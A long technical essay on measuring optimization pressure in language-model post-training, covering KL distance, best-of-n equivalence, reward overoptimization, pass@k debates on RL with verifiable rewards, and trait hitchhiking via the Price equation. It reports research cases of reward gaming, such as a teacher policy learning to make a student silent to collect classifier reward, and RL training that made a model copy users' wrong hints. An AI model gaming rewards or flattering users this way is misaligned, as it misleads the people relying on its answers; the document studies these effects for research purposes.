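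In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat measured reward as the sum of true quality and an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is not, some policies earn arbitrarily high measured reward at a KL distance close to zero, with no more true quality than the base model. They also prove that if both are light-tailed and independent, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty on KL distance raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit.

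Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one test with random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that maximized the larger model's score. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have moved 13 nats from the language model they used for comparison and gained less than 0.03 in average reward. This failure therefore seems unlikely for those reward models, although they caution that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality. A pass/fail reward like Run B's can't produce this failure, because the reward never exceeds 1.

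A bounded reward can still lead to bad behavior at a moderate KL distance. Cohen and colleagues had a policy play a teacher while the base model, Mixtral-8x7B, wrote the student's lines. An automatic classifier rewarded the teacher when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers set a strict limit on the KL distance for each 256-token conversation instead of penalizing it.

With 20 nats of KL, the policy learned to say nothing. A silent student counted as neutral, so the policy received half the maximum reward, which was apparently better than risking a negative reply. Most of the KL came at the start of the conversation. After a few empty turns, the base model also assigned high probability to more of them, so staying silent added almost no KL. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's conversations to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time.

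When conversations were longer but the limit on total KL distance was the same, the policy's KL distance per token was lower, but its replies were empty at least as often. A low per-token average is therefore weak evidence that a policy still replies well. Total distance is more informative, although GPT-3.5 rated a policy within just 10 nats of the base model as worse than that model in 85% of comparisons.

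### Large distances from trivial changes

KL compares the probabilities of each token without regard to what the tokens mean. In *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Na, Na and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model naming a small cat in a picture. KL can be equally large whether training moves nearly all the probability from "cat" to "kitten", which barely changes the meaning, or to "table", which makes the answer wrong. They propose a penalty that accounts for similarity of meaning, and report better results with it than with a KL penalty.

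British spelling would work the same way. If the base model uses it in 2% of answers and the trained model always uses it, the distance is at least 3.9 nats, slightly more than Run A's on medical prompts. Because the new spelling affects nearly every prompt, the average distance over all prompts is about 100 times Run A's, even though the model could be just as honest, helpful or flattering as before.

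Memorization produces an even larger distance. Suppose the developer again trains on the base model's own unselected answers, one to each of 5,000 questions, but continues until the model repeats them word for word. If answers average 500 tokens and the base model's surprise averages 1 bit per token, the distance on those questions is about 347 nats per answer. Yet each trait appears about as often across the 5,000 answers as it did before training.

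### Distance as a predictor of forgetting

Fine-tuning on a new task often makes a model worse at old ones, which researchers call forgetting. KL distance has performed best here as a measure of how widely training affects a model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and RL, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models had forgotten much less, even without a KL penalty.

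To find out why, they built a small network that learned to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and checked whether it could still recognize pictures of clothing. They measured several kinds of change and fitted a curve from each to the amount of forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(base ‖ trained) | 0.96 |
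| KL(trained ‖ base) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in the parameters, by three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal activity, by two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

The researchers measured all the distances on the new task's inputs, so they could predict forgetting without testing the old task. For the language models, KL(base ‖ trained) predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71.

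The researchers also constructed SFT labels that gave perfect accuracy at the smallest possible KL distance. A network trained on these labels forgot even less than one trained with RL. Another network, trained on an RL model's outputs, forgot roughly as much as the RL model did. RL's advantage therefore came from the responses the model learned to give. RL trains a model on its own attempts, so the model tends to reach a successful policy close to where it started, while SFT pulls it toward whatever answers the dataset contains.

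In Run A, for example, the closest policy that always gives the warning is the base model with its medical answers that lack the warning filtered out, which is 4.6 nats from the original. SFT also teaches the model the vocabulary and style of the employees who write the 5,000 examples by hand.

These results count against compute share as a proxy for optimization pressure. RL generally uses more FLOP per training token than SFT, yet it reached the same accuracy with a smaller shift from the base model and less damage to other capabilities.

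It is unclear how general this relationship is. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that RL forgot less than SFT and moved less in KL, but the correlation between distance and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, and some runs that moved further forgot less. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) added a KL penalty to SFT and mixed in ordinary web text, and the model kept its general knowledge while learning the new tasks. This is some evidence that KL distance affects forgetting, but the penalty may be only partly responsible, since they recommend combining it with the web text. All three papers study lost abilities, which may not coincide with changes in honesty or other dispositions.

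### How few tokens carry the shift

KL distance is a sum over tokens, so researchers can see which tokens in a response contribute to it. In math models trained with RLVR, they found that most tokens contribute very little.

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two RL-trained versions. It used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds 0.69 nats, which keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating the average. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of token positions for one version and more than 83% for the other, which was trained using DAPO without a KL penalty. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions.

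The team then let the base model write solutions to competition problems but took the next token from the RL model wherever the two diverged strongly. With the first version of the RL model, changing about 38 tokens per solution, or 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to the RL model's 25%. With the DAPO version, changing about 280 tokens, or 8%, raised accuracy from 8% to 44%. When the RL models wrote the solutions instead, inserting 29 tokens from the base model for the first version and 173 for the DAPO version brought accuracy back down to about 8%.

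*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan et al., 2026) reports that RL changed the most probable token at only about 1 to 4% of positions, and that the new top token was almost always among the base model's top five. Replacing the base model's token with the RL model's at every disagreement matched the RL model's accuracy exactly, but only because both models always chose their most probable token, so the replacements reproduced the RL model's own text. The informative results are that the models rarely disagreed and that random replacements didn't help.

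In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by letting the base model sample its tokens at random wherever the two models' first choices agreed. RL had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10% to 19.3%. Using the RL model's choice at about 4% of positions raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, which recovered 90% of the gain.

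The first word alone accounted for about a third of the gain. The RL model began its solutions with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. If the base model opened that way once in 1,000 solutions (an invented rate), always doing so would add 6.9 nats of KL. An unfamiliar greeting with the same base probability would add the same amount and might not help at all. A change that looks cosmetic can also change the rest of the solution. With tokens borrowed from the RL model, the base model's solutions became nearly twice as long, although it still chose 96% of the tokens itself.

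RL also narrowed the range of solutions. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model used 15.6 different openings on average and the RL model used 3.2. Given 256 attempts per problem, the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the RL model. The RL model had thus moved further from the base model than most of its accuracy gain required, and had lost some useful variety.

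The size of a shift at a token is also an imperfect guide to the shift's importance. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the signed change in each token's log-probability, which records whether training made the token more or less likely, separated the base model's outputs from the RL model's, while measures of size alone, such as divergence, did not. Using this signed change to choose which tokens to replace recovered the RL model's accuracy with the fewest replacements.

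Akgül and colleagues used the same concentration to make training cheaper. They sampled a few hundred solutions from a base model, found the positions where its next-token probabilities were most spread out, and trained it only at those positions to favor tokens that led to correct answers. They kept its probabilities elsewhere close to the original. Across three model families, this method matched or exceeded full RL on math benchmarks at roughly a thousandth of the training cost.

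## Best-of-n equivalence

Few people have a feel for how far 4.5 nats of KL distance is, but best-of-n sampling gives the number a concrete meaning. The developer draws n responses from the base model, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The model doesn't change, but the selected responses follow a new distribution, which has its own KL distance from the base model. Researchers can then describe a training run by the n that would have shifted the responses as much. For example, they might report that a model flatters users as much as if someone had picked the most flattering of 50 drafts.

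Developers also use best-of-n in practice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that the developers of Llama 2 fine-tuned the model on responses selected this way, and that several studies found best-of-n earned more reward than RL at the same KL distance.

### The formula and the cost of sampling

The standard formula for the distance is

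KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, suppose that no two responses have the same score. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base model's responses that score no higher. The base model's responses are spread evenly over these ranks, so their probability density is 1 everywhere. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n × uⁿ⁻¹. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of a response of rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹. KL is the average logarithm of this factor over best-of-n responses, or ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so KL equals ln n − (n − 1)/n.

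With best-of-n sampling, the KL distance is 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 4.5 nats at n = 256, so 16 times as much sampling adds 2.7 nats. Another 16-fold increase, to n = 4,096, adds 2.8 more. KL grows with the logarithm of compute here, so the ratio of compute is a very bad guide to the ratio of distances.

The benefit grows even more slowly. If scores follow a normal distribution, the √KL limit caps gains at 1.9 standard deviations for n = 16 and 3.0 for n = 256. Beirami and colleagues also prove that the selected response beats a single ordinary draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 94% at n = 16, so multiplying the compute by 16 raises it by less than 6 percentage points.

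### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula for best-of-n's KL distance, which researchers treated as exact for years, is an upper bound and can be far from the true value. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, and the reward prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the better output unless all n draws are the worse one, so the better output's probability is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. That probability can at most double, so the true KL distance cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 4.5 nats at n = 256 and keeps growing with n.

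The formula is accurate if the model is unlikely to draw the same response twice. More precisely, n² times the probability of the most likely response must be far below 1. Long answers with finely graded scores usually meet this condition. A pass/fail score breaks the derivation even for long answers, because many different responses tie. Mroueh proves that the formula is exact for a continuous score that determines the response and that, under a mild condition, it remains an upper bound when responses share a score.

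### The example runs as best-of-n

Suppose a selector picks a response with the trait whenever at least one of the n draws has it. If the base model shows the trait with probability p, best-of-n shows it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Raising the rate of the medical warning from 1% to 90%, as Run A did, takes about 230 draws. Run B raised the pass rate from 40% to 80%, which falls between the results of three draws (78%) and four (87%).

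| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute share | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.21 |
| Draws needed to match the trained model | About 230 | About 3 |
| KL according to the formula | 4.4 nats | 0.43 nats |
| True KL of best-of-n | 3.8 nats | 0.31 nats |

Run B's compute share is about 850,000 times Run A's, but its change in the trait on the relevant prompts is equivalent to far weaker selection.

A training run saves compute overall once the best-of-n sampling it replaces would have taken more compute than the run itself. Generating 229 extra drafts of a 500-token medical answer takes 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so Run A saves compute after about 65 medical prompts. Generating two extra 8,000-token attempts at a math problem takes 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so Run B would save compute only after 400 million problems.

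That comparison overstates the value of best-of-n, because Run B's selector needs a program that can check the answer. Users often ask questions that no program can check, and the trained model still has its 80% pass rate on similar problems that can't be checked this way.

The figure of 3 also assumes that the base model passes every problem 40% of the time. If it passes half of them 5% of the time and the other half 75% of the time, the average is still 40%, but reaching 80% takes 18 draws. If it always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest, no number of draws is enough.

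Finally, the equivalence applies only to the trait used for selection. If Run B also shifted the model's wording by 8 nats over a whole rollout, putting that distance into the formula would give best-of-8,100, even though the run's effect on the pass rate would still match best-of-3.

### Overoptimization and how methods spend KL

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known comparison of best-of-n and RL in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied how true quality changes as optimization against an imperfect reward model continues. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized a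 policy against a proxy, using either RL or best-of-n, and tracked the gold model's score.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers fitted a curve for each method, with d standing for √KL:

Best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

RL: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The curve, chosen using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (10 nats). Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the policy could move further before quality fell.

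RL needed a much larger KL divergence from the original policy than best-of-n did to achieve the same improvement, and also to do the same damage. Best-of-n searches close to the original policy, while each RL step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Without a KL penalty, RL's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the compute therefore adds at most 0.69 nats of divergence in best-of-n but roughly quadruples the divergence in RL.

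Gao and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods, although it gives clean trends within one method. The proxy score was a better common scale because best-of-n and RL had more similar gold scores at equal proxy scores than at equal KL, although RL eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

In the same experiments, training a proxy for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not change the gold score. Training for one pass over four times as many comparisons, which takes the same compute, gave a substantially better score.

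The experiments used GPT-3 models, one family of prompts and mostly default RL settings, so the constants are of historical interest. The general pattern has held up in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods that train a policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model, also overoptimize, and that the RL curve fits them too.

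More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much KL a given amount of human feedback can support. In their simplified model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 50,000 comparisons, the second limit is 11.5 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt, and 6.9 nats if 1% are. Beyond that point, more optimization can't increase the maximum gain, however much compute the developer has.

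Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with √(ln M), as predicted. The same law fitted both best-of-n and an idealized form of RL, in which they reweighted 8,192 sampled responses per prompt instead of training a policy. Reweighting can't introduce the incidental drift that training does. The extra KL that Gao and colleagues observed may therefore come from the training process rather than the objective, but Aouad and colleagues left tests with trained policies to future work.

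### Reaching rare behavior in steps

Best-of-n can only select responses that the base model produces. If the model shows a behavior once in a billion responses, a developer needs 2.3 billion draws per prompt for a 90% chance of seeing it. The corresponding KL distance is only about 18 nats. Training can cover that distance because it can do so gradually.

Suppose a developer runs best-of-16, trains the model to reproduce the selected responses perfectly, and then runs best-of-16 on the new model. If a base-model response has probability u of scoring below some threshold, the first round lowers that probability to u¹⁶ and the second lowers it to u²⁵⁶. Two rounds therefore match best-of-256 on the base model with 32 draws per prompt instead of 256. Eight rounds match best-of-4.3-billion with 128 draws. Real training copies imperfectly, but this example shows how repeated updates can reach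 responses too rare to find by sampling the base model.

This works only if the score distinguishes better from worse at every stage. A score for politeness or length usually does. If a test gives zero to everything except a one-in-a-billion success, all 16 draws will almost always score zero, and the first round will have no basis for choosing between them.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, developed a training method to address this problem. They gave a model 256 attempts at each math problem and picked 20 problems that it rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to these, then used RL on problems of suitable difficulty. After three such rounds, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was an average of 9.8 points higher than for the base models, across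 five models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions supplied something that RL alone had not, so the result is evidence for training in steps, not for RL alone.

### Base models with many attempts

Researchers have disputed since 2025 how far RLVR takes a model beyond its base model in practice. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It equals the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect checker.

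In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a science and math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model given 128 attempts per problem solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version.

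Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's success with many attempts. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models could solve. The base model solved 25 of these problems and gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The researchers also tried six RL algorithms on the same task. Every resulting model scored more than 40 points lower with one attempt than the base model did with 256. All six therefore produced much less improvement than best-of-256 with a perfect checker.

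Smaller tests give similar results. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), RL corrected a model's answers to 29 grade-school problems, all of which the base model solved within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, whereas distillation from a stronger model can add them. They acknowledge that even sampling tokens at random would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. The comparison is informative only because a few hundred attempts were enough.

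### Replies to the many-attempts result

One reply is that the runs were too short or too narrow. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes prolonged RL (ProRL) on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using about 16,000 GPU-hours of training on math, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A fixed KL penalty would eventually have stopped progress, so the researchers periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points on math and 54.8 on logic puzzles. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the evidence that ProRL extended what the model could solve comes from puzzles where the base model did poorly. That paper also reports that RL in stages brought a model to a 100% pass rate on an artificial family of problems designed to require new strategies.

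Another reply is that pass@k at large k falls when RL trains too long on problems the model can already solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model which solves a problem in one of eight attempts is practically certain to solve it in 256, so more training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256 but can make its solutions less varied. In their run, the last 15 of 20 passes over the training problems raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

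Chen and colleagues also found that during ordinary RL, the model began solving some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Failures earned a reward of −1, so the model could learn to avoid them even when no attempt succeeded.

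The checkpoint where RL starts may matter as well. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL after SFT on the same questions mostly concentrated the model on solutions it already had, while RL directly from a pretraining checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@32.

The most careful re-examination so far is Yang (2026), *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. Yang tested nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, in which the trained model leads its base model at small k but trails it at large k, and that result was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. Limits on response length also distorted the comparison. With an 8,000-token limit, one base model hit the limit on 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for its trained version.

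Yang then tested models on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one of them ProRL's, fell behind their shared base model at between about 10 and 60 attempts, while two 7-billion-parameter models did not fall behind. The deficits were only about 2 points after 128 attempts, and came from the 3% of problems that the base model sometimes solved and the trained model never did. On these problems, the trained model usually finished normally but kept giving the same wrong answer.

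Two of the problems show why no single n can describe such a run. The base model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL, the model solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts, about what best-of-15 would achieve, and the second in none. Best-of-n with a perfect checker would have improved both equally and could not have made either worse.

In a controlled experiment, Yang also trained copies of one base model with RL and with SFT. RL raised the single-attempt score by about 23 points, compared with 12 for SFT. At 4,096 attempts, the four RL models solved 10 to 17 fewer of 3,000 problems than the base model, although the crossover, where the base model overtakes the RL model, was statistically supported for only one of them. The SFT model solved 24 more problems than the base model.

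These results make it unlikely that RLVR is strictly limited to the base model's abilities, but they support a weaker form of the original claim. The base model can match much of what ordinary RLVR achieves on math if it gets a modest number of attempts, and longer training doesn't reliably extend the set of problems a model can solve. Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) relays the criticism that researchers often stop such runs after a few hundred steps, so the largest companies' RL runs may get further.

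## Selection pressure on a single trait

After prolonged reinforcement learning, a model that Yang tested solved one math problem far more often than its base model did, but never solved another. No single number describes that run's effect on problem solving, and traits such as honesty, flattery and verbosity have even less in common than two math problems do. Optimization pressure is therefore specific to both a training run and a trait. For example, Run A puts heavy pressure on the medical warning and none on the ability to solve equations.

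In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. In 1970 George Price published an equation that accounts for such changes. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived the same equation for language model training in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't target it but training still makes it more or less common because of the responses it occurs in.

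### Deriving the Price equation

Take a model before and after one update. For each response y, let s(y) be its trait score, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average score over the model's responses. Let ω(y) be the factor by which the update multiplied the response's probability:

ω(y) = P_new(y) / P_old(y)

The new trait level is the sum of P_new(y) × s(y) over all responses. Since P_new(y) is P_old(y) × ω(y), this equals the average of ω × s over the old model's responses. The average of ω itself over those responses is 1, because the new probabilities must add up to 1. The change in the trait level is therefore

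ΔT = E[ω × s] − E[s] = E[ω × s] − E[ω] × E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

where E is the average over the old model's responses and Cov is the covariance. In words, a trait becomes more common to the extent that the responses showing it are the ones whose probability the update raised. Soubki and colleagues call this the selection term.

If the score of a given response can itself change, the equation gains another term:

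ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

The added part, the transmission term, is zero for a trait that people can judge from the text alone, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The term matters when researchers score a trait from the network's internal activity, since an update can change how the network represents the same text.

The derivation assumes only that the old model gave nonzero probability to every response that the new model can give. It doesn't use rewards, so it holds for SFT as well as RL. It also holds for a whole run treated as one step. On medical prompts, Run A multiplied the probability of a warning by 90 and the probability of no warning by about 0.1. The average of ω × s is 0.01 × 90, or 0.90, and subtracting the original level of 0.01 gives a rise of 89 percentage points.

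### An unrewarded trait in four responses

Suppose Run B's model can respond to a math problem in four ways: the answer is right or wrong, and the response either opens by praising the user's question or doesn't. The checking program grades only the answer. Before Run B, praise happens to accompany right answers, perhaps because the model learned both from patient tutors. Run B doubles the probability of each right response and cuts the probability of each wrong one to a third of its earlier value, which raises the pass rate from 40% to 80%.

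| Response | Reward | Before | ω | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with praise | 1 | 30% | 2 | 60% |
| Right, without praise | 1 | 10% | 2 | 20% |
| Wrong, with praise | 0 | 20% | 1/3 | 6.7% |
| Wrong, without praise | 0 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3% |

Praise rises from 50% of responses to 67%, although no reward depended on it. The covariance gives the same increase, (0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1/3) − 0.5 ≈ 0.167. If training continued in this way until every answer was right, praise would level off at 75%, its share among right answers.

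Changing only which responses contain the praise changes the result. If half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contain it, its frequency stays at 50%. If a quarter of the right answers and two thirds of the wrong ones contain it, its frequency again starts at 50% but falls to 33%. The compute, rewards, pass rates and KL distance of 0.33 nats are identical in all three versions, yet the trait's frequency rises by 17 points in the first, stays the same in the second and falls by 17 points in the third.

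A developer can sometimes estimate which way an update will move a trait before making it. Suppose a small update changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage. The trait then changes in proportion to its current level times the average advantage of the responses that show it. In the table, 60% of the responses with praise are correct, compared with 40% of all responses, so their average advantage is 0.2. Multiplying this by the trait level of 0.5 gives 0.1, and the size of the resulting change depends on the learning rate.

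Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that show an unwanted trait. In this example, a penalty of 0.4 for praise would exactly cancel the initial pressure. A smaller penalty would only slow the rise in praise, while a larger one would make praise less common.

### When a trait cannot change

A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so the size of the pressure depends on how unevenly the update reweights responses, how much the trait varies between them, and how strongly the reweighting and the trait are correlated. Compute is not one of these factors, though more of it can allow more updates and so more reweighting. The trait level still does not change if the trait is the same in every response or is uncorrelated with the reweighting.

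Reweighting can't change how common a trait is if every response shows it or none does. The trait also has to vary among responses to the same prompt, because training changes the probabilities of responses but not of the users' prompts, so ω averages 1 for each prompt separately. Suppose a model always answers French questions in French and all others in English, and half of the questions are French. The trait "answers in French" has a level of 50% and varies across questions, but no update can select for it until the model sometimes answers the same question in either language.

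The equation also links a single trait to KL distance. For a small update, the variance of ω is about twice the KL distance between the old and new models. The trait level can then change by at most about

√(2 × KL × T × (1 − T))

For a trait that half of the responses show, this comes to √(KL/2), the limit that Pinsker's inequality gives for any trait. For a trait that 1% of responses show, a small update of the same KL distance can move the level only a fifth as far. A large shift in a rare trait, such as the one in Run A, needs either many small updates or one update that reweights responses very unevenly.

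Soubki and colleagues checked the equation in a simulated policy small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Every response had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward. The researchers made the trait more common among good responses, more common among bad ones, or unrelated to quality, but it never affected the reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait rose when it was more common among good responses and fell when it was more common among bad ones, while the average reward followed the same path in all three versions.

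### Following a user's wrong hints

Soubki and colleagues also trained a real model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on four-option arithmetic questions. The prompt included a hint such as "My guess is B". A response earned a reward if it chose the correct option, whether or not that option matched the hint. The researchers varied only how often the training hints were right (10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time), and included a control condition with no hints. Every run made 100 updates, each with 16 new questions and eight responses per question, and the researchers repeated each condition three times.

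They measured sycophancy on 512 other questions, always with wrong hints. They compared how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested that option and when it suggested a different wrong one. The difference is 0 if the model ignores hints and 1 if it always copies them.

By the end of training, the models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. In the 10%, 25% and no-hint conditions, changing the hint had almost no effect on the answers. All these runs were tiny, with the same number of rollouts and nearly the same compute. If a prompt and its response come to 150 tokens, generating the responses and updating on them took about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a twentieth of Run A's compute.

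The pattern makes sense if we compare copying the hint with guessing, which is right 25% of the time. Copying hints that are right 10% of the time is worse than guessing, copying hints that are right 25% of the time is no better, and copying hints that are right half the time doubles the score. Responses could have at most 16 tokens, which left little room to work out a calculation such as (36 + 22) × 6, so a small model probably had few better options.

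Hitchhiking may be a misleading name for this result. In the simulation, the trait merely occurred alongside good responses. Here, following the hint helped the model earn rewards, because the developer had chosen prompts with informative hints. The Price equation does not distinguish between a trait that causes reward and one that only accompanies it. The difference hardly matters for an audit, since the trait spreads in either case, but it affects the remedy. A developer could remove the pressure toward copying by making the training hints no better than chance, without changing the reward.

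The researchers estimated the selection term for every update and added up the results. In each condition, the final total was within 0.033 of the change they measured directly. The Price equation is an identity for a trait read off the text, so this comparison tests only whether about a thousand sampled responses per update are enough to estimate its terms. The effect of the hints on behavior is more informative.

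### Features inside the network

The other experiment concerned traits that readers can't see in a response. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Soubki and colleagues applied one to a middle layer of Qwen3.5-2B-Base and scored each response by a feature's highest value anywhere in the response.

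Before training, the researchers chose 15 features based on their correlation with correct answers on GSM8K: the five most positive, the five most negative, and five with almost none. They then trained the model on GSM8K for 20 updates, changing only layers above the one they were measuring. A given text therefore always produced the same feature values, and the transmission term was zero.

Features that had accompanied right answers generally became more active, and those that had accompanied wrong answers became less active. Unrelated features stayed near their starting levels overall, though some shifted temporarily. Across individual updates, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

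Most of the change in these features took place in the first three to five updates. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising after that, from 16% over the first three updates to 63% over the last three. So most of the run's compute went into updates that raised the reward but had little further effect on these features, which shows that pressure on a trait can fade within a single run while the model keeps improving.

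When the researchers repeated the experiment with all layers trainable, transmission became important for some features. For features that had accompanied right answers, the average size of transmission was 55% of the average change in the feature, compared with 2% for features that had accompanied wrong answers. Over the first three updates, one feature's level fell by about 0.05. Selection raised it by about 0.10, because the model was writing more of the kind of text that activated the feature, but transmission lowered it by about 0.15, because the updated network responded less to the same text. Someone who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that training was selecting against that kind of text.

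### Useful behavior that is too rare to be reinforced

The selection term depends on the reweighting that an update produces, which may not match what the reward favors. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the two differed. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles where a player must get past obstacles such as a locked chest. The key usually opens the chest, but in some games the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. After two failures with the key, switching to the hammer is more likely to work than trying the key again.

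The researchers wrote the training games, so they could control how often the games showed a switch at that point. They then used RL to reward the models for getting out of the room. When the games showed the switch in one in 23 such decisions, nine of ten RL runs with small groups of rollouts learned to make it. When the rate was one in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs did. RL reduced the small probability that these models assigned to the hammer by a quarter to a half. Switching would have earned more reward, but the models almost never tried it, and successes with the key kept making the key more probable.

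Whether the model learned to switch depended on the expected number of rollout groups that would reinforce use of the hammer, which the researchers could calculate before training. In the algorithm they used, a group of rollouts on the same puzzle reinforces use of the hammer only if at least one of them uses it and wins. The model learned to switch in one in ten runs when about 10 such groups were expected over the whole run, in half of the runs when about 35 were expected, and in nine in ten when about 80 were expected.

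This count can differ greatly between runs of the same size. With the most frequent switch, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave the models 102,400 attempts in groups of 4 or 16, and the models learned to switch in nine of ten runs at each group size. When the same number of attempts was divided into groups of 256, they learned to switch in one of ten. A group with several successes counts only once, so larger groups gave the models fewer occasions to learn.

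More compute helped when it produced more successful groups. No run had learned the switch at one in 232 on the original budget, but with four to eight times that budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly as the count predicted. For a switch ten times rarer, the researchers calculated that half of the runs would need about 40 times the original budget. These were very small models in an artificial world, so the threshold of 35 won't carry over to large ones. Changing the learning rate, the optimizer or the model's size moved the threshold, though the same count still predicted the result.

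Large runs can find rarer behavior than small ones, but they are still likely to miss extremely rare behavior. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL campaign that generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks. A behavior that a model shows once in ten billion responses has about a 1% chance of appearing even once in 100 million.

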